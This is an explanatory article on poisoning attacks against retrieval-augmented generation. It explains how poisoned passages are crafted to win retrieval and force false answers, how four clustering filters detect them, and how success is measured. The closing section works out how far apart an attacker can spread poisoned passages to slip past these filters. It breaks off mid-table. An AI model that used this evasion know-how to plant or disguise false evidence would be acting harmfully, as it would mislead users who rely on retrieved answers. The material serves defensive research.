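# Poisoning attacks that evade clustering filters on retrieved passages

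## Retrieval, corpus poisoning and how attacks are measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a text collection. Developers use RAG to supply facts missing from the model's training data and to reduce invented answers. The collection often draws on sources that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia or the open web, so attackers can try to plant false passages there. Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the collection to change the system's answers.

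Attackers usually plant several passages that support the same false answer, and these passages tend to resemble one another. A clustering filter groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes any group whose members are suspiciously alike. Attackers have responded with dispersal, which means making the poisoned passages different enough that they don't form such a group. Researchers have begun to test how well the filters work against dispersal. Most of these tests appear in preprints from 2025 and 2026 and use benchmark questions with short factual answers. Their results may not apply to open-ended questions or private document collections.

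### One question through the system

Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, includes the question "Who wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible?", to which the right answer is Lalo Schifrin. Before any question arrives, a text encoder turns every passage into an embedding, a vector placed so that related texts lie close together. An encoder then turns the question into a vector too. The retriever scores each passage by the similarity of its vector to the question's and returns the K passages with the highest scores. Many experiments set K, the retrieval depth, to five. The system puts these passages and the question in the model's input, and the model writes an answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) breaks this pipeline into eight steps, six of them before the model receives anything. A filter on retrieved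 passages runs between search and generation.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. If both vectors have length one, cosine and ordinary distance carry the same information, because

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v).$$

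A cosine of 0.98 thus corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1. A filter can equivalently define "tight" by high cosines or by short distances. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for instance, scales all embeddings to length one and then uses distances.

Some retrievers rank passages by the plain dot product, without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so a passage with a long vector can score well even if its direction is no closer to the question's. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of retrieval particularly vulnerable in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The filter may use a different encoder from the retriever, as it does in GuardRAG, so two passages that are close together under one encoder may not be as close under the other.

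### The two conditions of PoisonedRAG

This line of work starts with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a target answer, the false answer the system is supposed to give, such as John Williams as the composer of the *Mission: Impossible* theme. A poisoned passage must then meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires its embedding to be close enough to the question's to reach the top K. The generation condition requires the model to produce the target answer when given that passage as its only context.

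The two conditions conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each passage two parts, one for each condition. In the simpler version, the retrieval part repeats the question. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can instead compute wording with a higher similarity score.

An ablation on NQ, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, tested the two parts of the poisoned passages separately. Passages with only the repeated question always reached the top five but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. Passages with only the false text produced it for 69%, since about half of them never reached the model. Passages with both parts produced it for 97%. The repeated question is less necessary on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages,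 because the false text alone reached the top five almost every time.

With five poisoned passages per question, PoisonedRAG obtained the target answer for 97% of questions on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, a collection of web documents. Each figure comes from testing a now-old model on 100 questions, but newer models are still susceptible to corpus poisoning. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a later attack on HotpotQA with defences switched on. On average, the attack succeeded for about 62% of questions when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and about 55% when Claude-Haiku-4.5 did.

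### Why several passages, and why they come out alike

The poison budget, B, is the number of passages the attacker may add for one question. It is independent of K, the number of passages the system retrieves, so B can be smaller or larger than K.

The generation condition considers a passage on its own, but in practice the passage competes with benign ones. Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned passages among the five that the model received. On NQ, with the question-repeating version, the target answer appeared for 48% of questions with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Adding poisoned passages therefore helps the attack both by displacing benign passages and by letting the poisoned ones reinforce one another. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) fixes its budget at six so that poisoned passages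 displace benign ones and dominate the top ten.

Poisoning succeeds less often when the collection contains plenty of correct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues expanded the NQ collection with more passages supporting the right answers, the same attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and far fewer of the poisoned passages reached the top K. Retrieving more passages helps less. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when 50 passages were retrieved and at most five were poisoned. Some attackers plant only one strong passage, as in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), although this makes the attack harder.

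When an attacker uses several poisoned passages to support one false answer to a question, the passages tend to have similar wording, document style and supporting stories, because the writer starts each one from the same question and claim. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divide and Doubt* that this happens even when the sentences are paraphrases. Repeating the question in each passage increases the similarity. Jung and colleagues explain that the repeated text moves every poisoned passage's embedding closer to the question's, and so closer to the others.

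Zou and colleagues found that deleting exact duplicates did not change the attack's success rate, because the model that wrote the false texts had worded each one differently. Embeddings capture similarities that exact matching misses. In 896 of the 900 cases that Jiao and colleagues examined, across three attacks and three datasets, the poisoned passages lay closer to one another than to the benign passages retrieved with them. However, none of the three attacks was designed to spread its passages apart in embedding space.

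### What the attacker can do and know

The studies share a threat model in which the attacker can add passages to the collection but cannot remove benign passages or change the retriever, the filter, the answering model or the user's question. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corpus poisoning, which supplies misleading evidence, from prompt injection, which hides instructions in a passage, and backdoor attacks, which take effect only when a trigger is present.

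The attacker also knows which question to poison, but the attack usually still works when users word that question differently. When Zou and colleagues reworded the NQ questions after planting the passages, the success rate fell from 97% to 87%.

Attackers' knowledge of the system varies more. White-box access to a component means knowing its internals, such as its parameters, and black-box access means working without them. The terms are useful only when the component is named. PoisonedRAG, for example, has white-box and black-box versions with respect to the retriever, but the attacker has no access to the answering model in either. Definitions of black-box access also differ, since Arzanipour and colleagues' scheme lets a black-box attacker query the RAG system and observe its answers, while PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker cannot query the retriever or the model.

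An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The designer may also use feedback, such as which passages the filter removed, to revise the attack, but this is not required. Chen and colleagues designed their passages with clustering filters in mind but used no feedback from the filters. PoisonedRAG is not adaptive in this sense because it appeared before the clustering filters that researchers now test against it. A filter's success against PoisonedRAG is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about the filter. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which studies a defence based on how strongly each passage influences the model, found that adaptive attacks evaded filtering more often but needed strong access and separate optimisation for every question.

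### Counting wrong answers

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested questions on which the system gives the target answer. Most studies measure it by string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the target answer occurs anywhere in the response. Zou and colleagues compared string matching with their own reading of the responses and found that the resulting ASRs differed by at most eight percentage points. In one mismatch, GPT-4 was asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* and attributed it to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and to Andrew Lloyd Webber in reality. String matching counts this response as a success because it contains the target answer, John Williams, even though GPT-4 also identified the real composer.

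Strict ASR also requires that the correct answer be absent. Chen and colleagues define success on one question as

$$S_q = M(\text{target}, \text{response}) \times \bigl(1 - M(\text{correct}, \text{response})\bigr),$$

where *M* is 1 if the answer occurs in the response and 0 otherwise; strict ASR is the average of *S* over all questions. The difference can be large. In one of Jiao and colleagues' tests on NQ, GPT-5 behind their filter had an ASR of 13%, yet 99% of its responses contained the correct answer. Strict ASR there can be no more than 1%.

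Even the strict measure counts a response that mentions the target answer only to doubt it, provided the response does not also name the right one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) also excludes refusals. Other papers ask a second language model whether the response endorses the false answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, used both string matching and a judging model to score the same HotpotQA responses from Llama-3-8B, with one poisoned passage per question. String matching counted 60 successes in 100 both without a defence and with TrustRAG, which combines a clustering filter with a later check for conflicting evidence. The judging model counted 35 without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG, a reduction of about two thirds that string matching missed entirely. The choice of method does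 not always matter this much. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern of results under both.

Studies also calculate success rates over different sets of questions. Jiao and colleagues compute ASR over all tested questions, including those for which no poison reached the top K. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a "bypass rate" over only the questions on which the attack worked without a defence. If an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 questions without a filter, and on 20 of those 80 with one, the bypass rate is 25%, while those 20 successes amount to an ASR of 20%. A bypass rate also misses any question on which the defence itself causes the false answer. Dahal and Xiong read the responses by hand and confirmed six such cases in the TrustRAG test.

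### Why removing most of the poison may not be enough

Two further measures evaluate the filter itself. The poison filtering rate is the share of retrieved poisoned passages that the filter removes, and the clean filtering rate is the share of retrieved benign passages that it wrongly removes. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that TrustRAG, applied to sets of ten retrieved passages, removed 98.0% to 99.6% of the poisoned passages, depending on the form in which the poisoned text was stored, and 12.2% of the benign ones.

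Neither rate determines how many answers are wrong. Suppose 100 questions each retrieve five poisoned and five benign passages. One filter removes all the poison on 80 questions and none on the other 20. Its poison filtering rate is 80%, and the poison can mislead the model on at most 20 questions. A second filter has the same rate but removes four of the five poisoned passages on every question, along with one benign passage. The model then receives one poisoned passage among five, a mixture for which Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 48% on NQ. If that rate held here, 48 answers would be wrong, and more would be if the lost benign passage contained the right answer.

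The attack success rate (ASR) after filtering also depends on the answering model. In Jiao and colleagues' test of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, the filter removed 95% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the benign ones regardless of the answering model, but the remaining ASR was 2% with GPT-4o and 20% with Llama-2-7B.

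## How clustering filters find poisoned passages

Four published systems, TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG, use the similarity between poisoned passages to identify and remove them. They differ in which passages they compare, how similar passages must be to be flagged, and how many they remove. The clustering steps need no labelled examples of poison and don't check a passage's claims against the facts. They work only if the poisoned passages are similar to each other.

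### How close together the poison lies

Evidence for this premise comes from the 900 cases mentioned earlier, for which Jiao and colleagues used 100 questions with each pairing of attack and dataset. Two of the attacks were the versions of PoisonedRAG with black-box and white-box access to the retriever. The third was POISONCRAFT, which builds its passages around a shared block of text. For each question, the researchers measured the mean distance between poisoned passages, $d_{PP}$, and the mean distance from poisoned to benign passages, $d_{PB}$, and took the ratio

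$$\rho = \frac{d_{PP}}{d_{PB}}.$$

In 896 cases, this ratio was below 1. The researchers also ran GuardRAG's clustering step on the same passages, and in 862 cases all the retrieved poisoned passages fell into one cluster. The 862 figure matters more for a filter that removes whole clusters. The averages below also include $d_{BB}$, the mean distance between benign passages.

| Attack | Dataset | $d_{PP}$ | $d_{BB}$ | $d_{PB}$ | Cases with all poison in one cluster |
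|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box retriever | NQ | 0.376 | 0.683 | 0.724 | 100% |
| | HotpotQA | 0.347 | 0.649 | 0.737 | 100% |
| | MS MARCO | 0.383 | 0.679 | 0.599 | 90% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box retriever | NQ | 0.524 | 0.683 | 0.742 | 96% |
| | HotpotQA | 0.490 | 0.649 | 0.762 | 94% |
| | MS MARCO | 0.521 | 0.679 | 0.628 | 82% |
| POISONCRAFT | NQ | 0.264 | 0.683 | 0.783 | 100% |
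| | HotpotQA | 0.220 | 0.649 | 0.806 | 100% |
| | MS MARCO | 0.237 | 0.679 | 0.724 | 100% |

The premise is weakest on MS MARCO. Under both versions of PoisonedRAG, the poisoned passages in that dataset are closer to the benign passages than the benign passages are to one another. The poisoned passages still form a group, but it lies among the benign ones, so the two are harder to separate.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), which introduces RAGDefender, reports a much wider separation on the same dataset. The mean cosine similarity was 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among benign ones. For unit-length vectors, these correspond to distances of about 0.22 and 1.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.68 for black-box PoisonedRAG in the table. RAGDefender and GuardRAG use different encoders, which probably explains part of the difference. A threshold chosen for one encoder may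 therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

The 900 cases come from three attacks whose writers didn't try to spread out the poisoned passages, so the statistics cover only poison written with no reason to do so.

### TrustRAG: two groups and two similarity tests

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, place a clustering filter directly after retrieval. Its input is the set of retrieved passages, usually five, which an encoder called SimCSE turns into embeddings. The K-means algorithm then divides them into two groups. (The K in its name is the number of groups and has nothing to do with retrieval depth.) The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its passages, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In this way it looks for the division that minimises

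$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\;\sum_{j \in C_i} \|h_j - \mu_i\|^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the embedding of passage *j*, $C_i$ is a group and $\mu_i$ is its mean.

In a later workshop version of the paper, Zhou, Lee and colleagues say they use two groups because a third would only split the benign passages artificially. The filter would then need extra rules to put them back together.

K-means returns two groups whether or not any passage is poisoned, so the division proves nothing on its own. TrustRAG looks for poison in the similarity within a group, using a cosine threshold of 0.85 and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.25. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording. If two texts have *m* and *n* words, and their longest common sequence of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, has length *L*, the usual form of the score is

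$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The sentences "John Williams composed the Mission: Impossible theme" and "The composer John Williams wrote the Mission: Impossible theme" have seven and nine words and share six words in the same order, so they score 12/16, or 0.75. The first sentence and "Lalo Schifrin wrote the music for the television series" share only the word "the" and score 0.125.

The ROUGE-L test protects benign passages. When an attacker plants only one poisoned passage, K-means may group it with benign ones, and removing that group would discard good evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that a poisoned and a benign passage overlap less in wording than two poisoned passages do, so the filter keeps groups with low overlap. In TrustRAG's second stage, the answering model checks the remaining passages against one another and against its own knowledge.

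Zhou and colleagues measured poison detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of removed passages that were poisoned with the share of poisoned passages that the filter removed. On NQ, the ROUGE-L test raised F1 from 72.0% to 94.3% with three poisoned passages planted, but lowered it from 35.8% to 3.1% with one. The first stage lets almost every lone poisoned passage through, as its designers intended, and leaves it to the second stage.

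The exact thresholds made little difference in these tests. When Zhou and colleagues varied the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 and the cosine threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, F1 changed by at most 1.3%. The encoder mattered more. On NQ with three poisoned passages, F1 was 96.9% with the BGE encoder but 87.4% with BERT, an older model.

### SeCon-RAG: closeness to a cluster centre

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, run their filter before retrieval, on the whole text collection. K-means divides all the documents into clusters, and the filter flags any document that lies too close to the centre of its own cluster. For a document *d* with embedding $m(d)$ in a cluster with centre $\mu_i$, the rule is

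$$\text{sim}\bigl(m(d), \mu_i\bigr) > \tau_{\text{cluster}},$$

where sim is the cosine rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\tau_{\text{cluster}}$ is an adjustable threshold. This follows the paper's explanation in words, which is that documents packed tightly around a centre are likely to be poison. The printed formulas have the inequality the other way round and, taken together, would remove the documents farther from the centre. That contradicts the stated purpose and is probably a slip in notation.

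A flag from the cluster filter isn't enough to remove a document. A language model also extracts the document's entities, its apparent intent and the relations between the entities. It compares the result with a small set of documents that people have chosen as correct and gives a similarity score, $g(d)$, between 0 and 1. SeCon-RAG removes a document only if

$$\text{sim}\bigl(m(d), \mu_i\bigr) > \tau_{\text{cluster}} \quad\text{and}\quad g(d) \le \tau_{\text{semantic}}.$$

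Si and colleagues chose this double condition to avoid discarding useful documents that merely share a topic. It also lets through any poisoned document that passes either test.

TrustRAG clusters only the retrieved passages, so five poisoned ones can make up a whole cluster and determine its centre. If a filter instead clusters a whole collection such as NQ's, which has 2.7 million passages, five have almost no effect on a centre unless there are very many clusters. They could form a tight group and still be far from their cluster's centre. The rule therefore tests whether a document is typical of its cluster, which is only an indirect sign that an attacker has planted several like it.

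### RAGDefender: first how many, then which

RAGDefender estimates the number of poisoned passages, $N_{\text{adv}}$, among those retrieved, and then picks that many to remove. Kim and colleagues give two ways to make the estimate, depending on the type of question.

For a question that a single passage can answer, as in NQ and MS MARCO, RAGDefender uses hierarchical agglomerative clustering. This method starts with every passage in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, here until two remain. The filter must then decide which of the two contains the poison. It finds the five most important words in the retrieved set with TF-IDF, a score that favours words frequent in one passage but rare across the others. It then counts the passages that contain more than half of those words. If $N_{\text{TF-IDF}}$ is that count, *n* is the number of retrieved passages and $n_{\min}$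 is the size of the smaller cluster, then

$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{TF-IDF}} \le n/2,\\ n - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that poisoned passages repeat the keywords of the false claim. If most passages contain those keywords, the poison is probably in the larger cluster. Neither cluster can be empty, so this method always removes at least one passage, even when none are poisoned.

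Questions that combine facts from several passages, as in HotpotQA, need a different estimate because the benign passages cover different subjects and may not form a cluster. RAGDefender therefore computes two numbers for each passage *i*: its mean similarity to the others, $a_i$, and its median similarity to them, $b_i$. It counts the passages that are above average on both:

$$N_{\text{adv}} = \#\{\, i : a_i > \bar{a} \ \text{ and } \ b_i > \tilde{b} \,\},$$

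where $\bar{a}$ is the mean of all the $a_i$ and $\tilde{b}$ is the median of all the $b_i$. No more than half of a set of numbers can exceed its median, so this formula never marks more than half of the passages for removal. If poisoned passages outnumber benign ones, some of them must survive.

The second step is the same for both types of question. A group of $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages contains $N_{\text{adv}}(N_{\text{adv}}-1)/2$ pairs, so the filter selects that many of the most similar pairs in the retrieved set, or one pair if the formula gives zero. Each passage then receives a score from the selected pairs that include it:

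$$f_i = \sum_{j\,:\,(i,j)\ \text{selected}} \operatorname{sgn}(s_{ij})\,|s_{ij}|^2,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of passages *i* and *j*. The filter removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages with the highest scores.

Suppose the retriever returns four poisoned and three benign passages. Clustering separates them correctly, and the four poisoned passages contain most of the keywords. Four is more than half of seven, so the filter estimates that there are 7 − 3 = 4 poisoned passages and selects the six most similar pairs. If every pair of poisoned passages has a cosine of 0.9 and all other pairs are less similar, the filter selects the six pairs of poisoned passages. Each poisoned passage appears in three of these pairs and scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43. The benign passages score zero, so the filter removes the four poisoned passages.

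The ranking can correct errors in how the clustering groups passages, but not errors in the estimated number of poisoned passages. On NQ, with 20 poisoned and five benign passages per question, RAGDefender estimated an average of 21.4 poisoned passages and detected 94% of the actual ones. If it removed the passages it detected, about 19 of the 21.4 removed per question were poisoned and the other two or three were benign.

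Kim and colleagues also tested each step alone on NQ with 30 poisoned passages per question. Averaged over six answering models, ASR was 34% with the first step alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both. In the second-step test, the filter was set to assume that half of the passages were poisoned, so it left at least a dozen poisoned passages in place however well it ranked them. The second step's performance therefore depends heavily on the estimated share of poisoned passages.

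### GuardRAG: a new threshold for each question

GuardRAG defines "close" separately for each question, based on the passages retrieved. It first retrieves ten passages instead of five, to bring in more benign evidence. It then drops near-duplicates, keeping only the higher-ranked passage of any pair whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

To set the threshold, GuardRAG finds the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour:

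$$\delta_j = \min_{t \ne j} \|h_j - h_t\|.$$

It sorts these distances from smallest to largest, $\delta_{(1)} \le \delta_{(2)} \le \dots \le \delta_{(n)}$, and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. If that gap lies between positions $j^*$ and $j^*+1$, the threshold is its midpoint:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\delta_{(j^*)} + \delta_{(j^*+1)}}{2}.$$

The largest gap should separate poisoned passages from benign ones, because only poisoned passages are expected to have near neighbours. Jiao and colleagues also set a cap of 0.702 to keep the filter from merging loosely related benign passages. If $\hat{\tau}$ exceeds the cap, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero and removes no cluster. The cap is 0.8 times the average distance between benign passages, which they measured as 0.877 on 300 separate questions. In their concentration statistics, however, this kind of distance averages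 only 0.65 to 0.68. By those figures, the cap is above the typical benign distance and less cautious than the researchers intended.

GuardRAG then applies hierarchical agglomerative clustering, but stops merging at the threshold instead of at a fixed number of clusters. The distance between two clusters *A* and *B* is the average over all pairs with one member in each, a rule known as average linkage:

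$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\|h_a - h_b\|.$$

Each resulting cluster $C_i$ receives a suspicion score. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of its embeddings, $\sigma_i$ the average distance of its members from that mean, *q* the question's embedding and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Then

$$S_i = \cos(q, \mu_i)\,\cdot\,\log(|C_i|+1)\,\cdot\,\frac{1}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}.$$

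A cluster gets a high suspicion score if it is relevant to the question, large and compact. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster among those with at least three members and keeps everything else. Without this minimum, the filter would usually remove an isolated passage, because a cluster with one member has $\sigma_i = 0$ and so an enormous score.

A small, compact cluster can outscore a larger, looser one because the score grows only logarithmically with size. Suppose two clusters are equally relevant to the question. One has five members at an average distance of 0.3 from the centre, for a score of 1.79/0.3 ≈ 6.0. The other has three members at an average distance of 0.2, for a score of 1.39/0.2 ≈ 6.9. GuardRAG removes the cluster of three and passes the cluster of five to the model.

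### The Schmeichel example

One of Jiao and colleagues' HotpotQA cases shows these steps in practice. The question concerns the footballer Kasper Schmeichel and asks what the International Federation of Football History & Statistics voted his father to be in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and the target answer is "World's Best Defender". The ten retrieved passages include five poisoned ones, one that gives the correct answer, one that identifies Peter Schmeichel as the father, and three with irrelevant background. Sorted by distance to the nearest neighbour, they are:

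| Passage | Content | Nearest-neighbour distance | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoned | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| 3 | Poisoned | 0.319 | 0.005 |
| 5 | Poisoned | 0.324 | 0.013 |
| 2 | Poisoned | 0.338 | 0.025 |
| 4 | Poisoned | 0.362 | **0.248** |
| 6 | Correct answer | 0.611 | 0.002 |
| 7 | Identifies the father | 0.612 | 0.123 |
| 8 | Background | 0.735 | 0.065 |
| 10 | Background | 0.800 | 0.151 |
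| 9 | Background | 0.951 | |

The largest gap lies between 0.362 and 0.611, so the threshold is (0.362337 + 0.610519)/2 = 0.486, well below the cap. None of the five unpoisoned passages has a neighbour within that distance, so none can join a cluster. The five poisoned passages form the only cluster with three or more members, so GuardRAG removes it without comparing scores. The model receives the other five passages and answers correctly.

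The threshold depends on the benign passages as well as the poisoned ones. If passage 9 had been more than about 1.05 from its nearest neighbour, the last gap in the table would have been the largest. The midpoint would then have exceeded 0.92, the cap would have reduced the threshold to zero, and all five poisoned passages would have reached the model.

### Tightness without density

Zhou and colleagues describe poison as a high-density cluster, but K-means isn't strictly a density-based algorithm. It assigns every passage to the nearest centre, including passages far from all the others. DBSCAN, the standard density-based method, checks whether enough passages fall within a fixed radius of each passage. Jiao and colleagues' tests set that minimum at three. Passages in connected dense areas form a cluster, and DBSCAN labels the rest as noise. Hierarchical clustering with average linkage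 doesn't measure density this way either.

All four filters treat closeness between passages as evidence of poisoning, but they measure it at different steps. TrustRAG tests similarity after grouping the passages, and SeCon-RAG measures distance from a centre. RAGDefender ranks passages by their most similar pairs, while GuardRAG uses distance both to form clusters and to score them.

DBSCAN, a true density-based method, hasn't worked better so far. Kim and colleagues tested three clustering algorithms in RAGDefender on NQ, with 20 poisoned passages per question. Averaged over six models, the attack success rate was 6% with hierarchical clustering, 16% with K-means and 44% with DBSCAN. They argue that K-means does worse than hierarchical clustering because it assumes round clusters. When Jiao and colleagues used DBSCAN in GuardRAG, it removed 48% of the benign passages on MS MARCO, compared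 with 10% for hierarchical clustering. Both DBSCAN results depend on the radius chosen, and a better choice might narrow the difference.

Clustering itself takes little computation. With TrustRAG's K-means step, runs on NQ took about 1.4 times as long, and RAGDefender took 0.77 seconds per question without a graphics processor. GuardRAG makes no additional calls to a language model, but SeCon-RAG's second test uses one to analyse documents.

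### Results against attacks that ignore the filter

Published success rates aren't directly comparable across filters because the tests use different numbers of benign and poisoned passages. TrustRAG's main tests retrieve five passages, of which up to five are poisoned, and GuardRAG's retrieve ten, of which five are poisoned. RAGDefender's tests on NQ use five benign passages and up to 30 poisoned ones.

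Zhou and colleagues report results for TrustRAG's first stage alone, which separates the filter's effect from that of the later checks. The table gives ASR on NQ under PoisonedRAG, with no defence and with only the first stage. The poisoned passages in these tests didn't repeat the question, so their similarity came only from the false text.

| Poisoned passages planted | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
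|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% → 40% | 73% → 50% | 39% → 35% |
| 2 | 62% → 2% | 93% → 2% | 49% → 3% |
| 3 | 79% → 2% | 97% → 3% | 60% → 3% |
| 4 | 84% → 18% | 98% → 19% | 69% → 15% |
| 5 | 88% → 3% | 98% → 6% | 80% → 6% |

The filter works well when the attacker plants two or more poisoned passages but does little against a single one. This pattern also holds on MS MARCO and HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, for example, the first stage reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 94–99% to 2–12% when the attacker planted two to five passages. ASR rises at four planted passages on all three datasets, possibly because K-means sometimes groups a lone benign passage with a poisoned one, and the ROUGE-L test then keeps both.

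Si and colleagues tested SeCon-RAG on the same three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-12B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-7B, and report consistently low attack success rates. Those results are for the complete system, which includes the comparison with verified documents and a further check for conflicting evidence, so they can't show how much the cluster filter contributes.

RAGDefender performed best on NQ with 20 poisoned passages per question. With GPT-4o, Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% under each of three attacks: PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages with typographical errors, and one that uses misleading text from a language model. With Gemini-1.5-pro, the filter reduced ASR from 89% to 2%. On MS MARCO with equal numbers of poisoned and benign passages, ASR under PoisonedRAG ranged from 2% with GPT-4o to 10% with two Vicuna models. It rose to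 between 8% and 15% across the six models when poisoned passages outnumbered benign ones six to one. Changing the retriever made almost no difference.

The filter was much less reliable inside other RAG designs. Kim and colleagues added it to three of them, using LLaMA-7B and six poisoned passages for every benign one:

| RAG design | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendedRAG | 89% → 62% | 94% → 45% | 87% → 78% |
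| REPLUG | 76% → 11% | 81% → 32% | 66% → 14% |
| SELF-RAG | 73% → 5% | 62% → 24% | 57% → 10% |

On MS MARCO with BlendedRAG, the attack still succeeded on 78% of questions, even though the attacker did nothing to avoid the filter. REPLUG and SELF-RAG did worst on HotpotQA. RAGDefender's limit on how many passages it can remove for such questions may contribute, but BlendedRAG doesn't follow the same pattern.

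Jiao and colleagues ran an ablation of GuardRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages. Without a filter, raising the retrieval depth from five to ten only lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 76% to 74%. Clustering and removal at a depth of five lowered it to 8%, but only 60% of the responses contained the correct answer. The full method, with ten passages, had an ASR of 3% and an accuracy of 86%. Clustering therefore prevents most of the successful attacks, and the extra passages mainly help the model find the right answer after filtering.

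GuardRAG reduces ASR more for models that the poison misleads more easily. When five of the ten passages were poisoned by black-box PoisonedRAG, ASR against GPT-4o ranged across datasets from 23% to 40% without a defence and from 0% to 8% with GuardRAG. Against Llama-2-13B, it ranged from 77% to 87% without a defence and from 2% to 8% with GuardRAG.

The main test covers all three attacks and six answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each table cell gives the poison filtering rate, then the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the models.

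| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box retriever | 100%, 0.8% | 100%, 4.0% | 95%, 8.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box retriever | 98%, 5.7% | 99%, 6.0% | 87%, 16.2% |
| POISONCRAFT | 98%, 4.5% | 99%, 2.2% | 99%, 2.7% |

GuardRAG did worst against white-box PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, where it missed 13% of the poisoned passages and the average ASR was about twice that of the black-box version. This combination also had the lowest rate of all the poisoned passages falling into one cluster, at 82% of cases. The white-box attack adjusts its passages only to make the retriever rank them higher, so the looser grouping is a side effect.

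## How much room the threshold leaves for spread-out poison

The white-box version of PoisonedRAG loosened its group of passages by accident, and GuardRAG missed more of them as a result. An attacker who spreads the passages out on purpose could spread them further, but each passage has to stay close enough to the question for the retriever to return it, which also keeps the passages fairly close to one another. In practice the attacker can stop well before that limit, because these filters flag passages that are closer together than benign ones. The poison only has to be about as spread out as the benign passages around it.

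### How far apart passages can be while staying near the question

The following bound is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose the attacker plants $B$ passages whose unit-length embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_B$ each have cosine $s$ with the question's unit-length embedding $q$. Let $\bar c$ be the mean cosine between different planted passages.

Add the B embeddings together. The sum has a component of length *Bs* in the direction of the question, so its squared length is at least $B^2s^2$. Multiplying out the same squared length gives 1 for each vector paired with itself and $\bar c$, on average, for each of the $B(B-1)$ ordered pairs of different vectors. Therefore

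$$B + B(B-1)\,\bar c = \Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i\Bigr\|^2 \ge B^2 s^2,$$

and solving for $\bar c$ gives

$$\bar c \;\ge\; \frac{Bs^2-1}{B-1} \;=\; s^2 - \frac{1-s^2}{B-1}.$$

For five passages with *s* = 0.7, the bound is 0.49 − 0.51/4, or about 0.36, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.13. If the passages' cosines with the question differ, the bound still holds with *s* as their average.

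The passages reach the bound when the parts of their embeddings that point away from the question cancel out. The most even way to arrange these parts is a regular simplex, in which the directions are equally far apart, like those from the centre of a triangle or tetrahedron to its corners. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the cosine between every pair of *n* unit vectors in this arrangement as −1/(*n* − 1). The arrangement needs at least *n* − 1 dimensions, and text embeddings usually have hundreds, so five passages would fit easily.

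The table gives the lowest possible mean cosine for several values of *s* and B.

| Cosine with the question | 2 passages | 3 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
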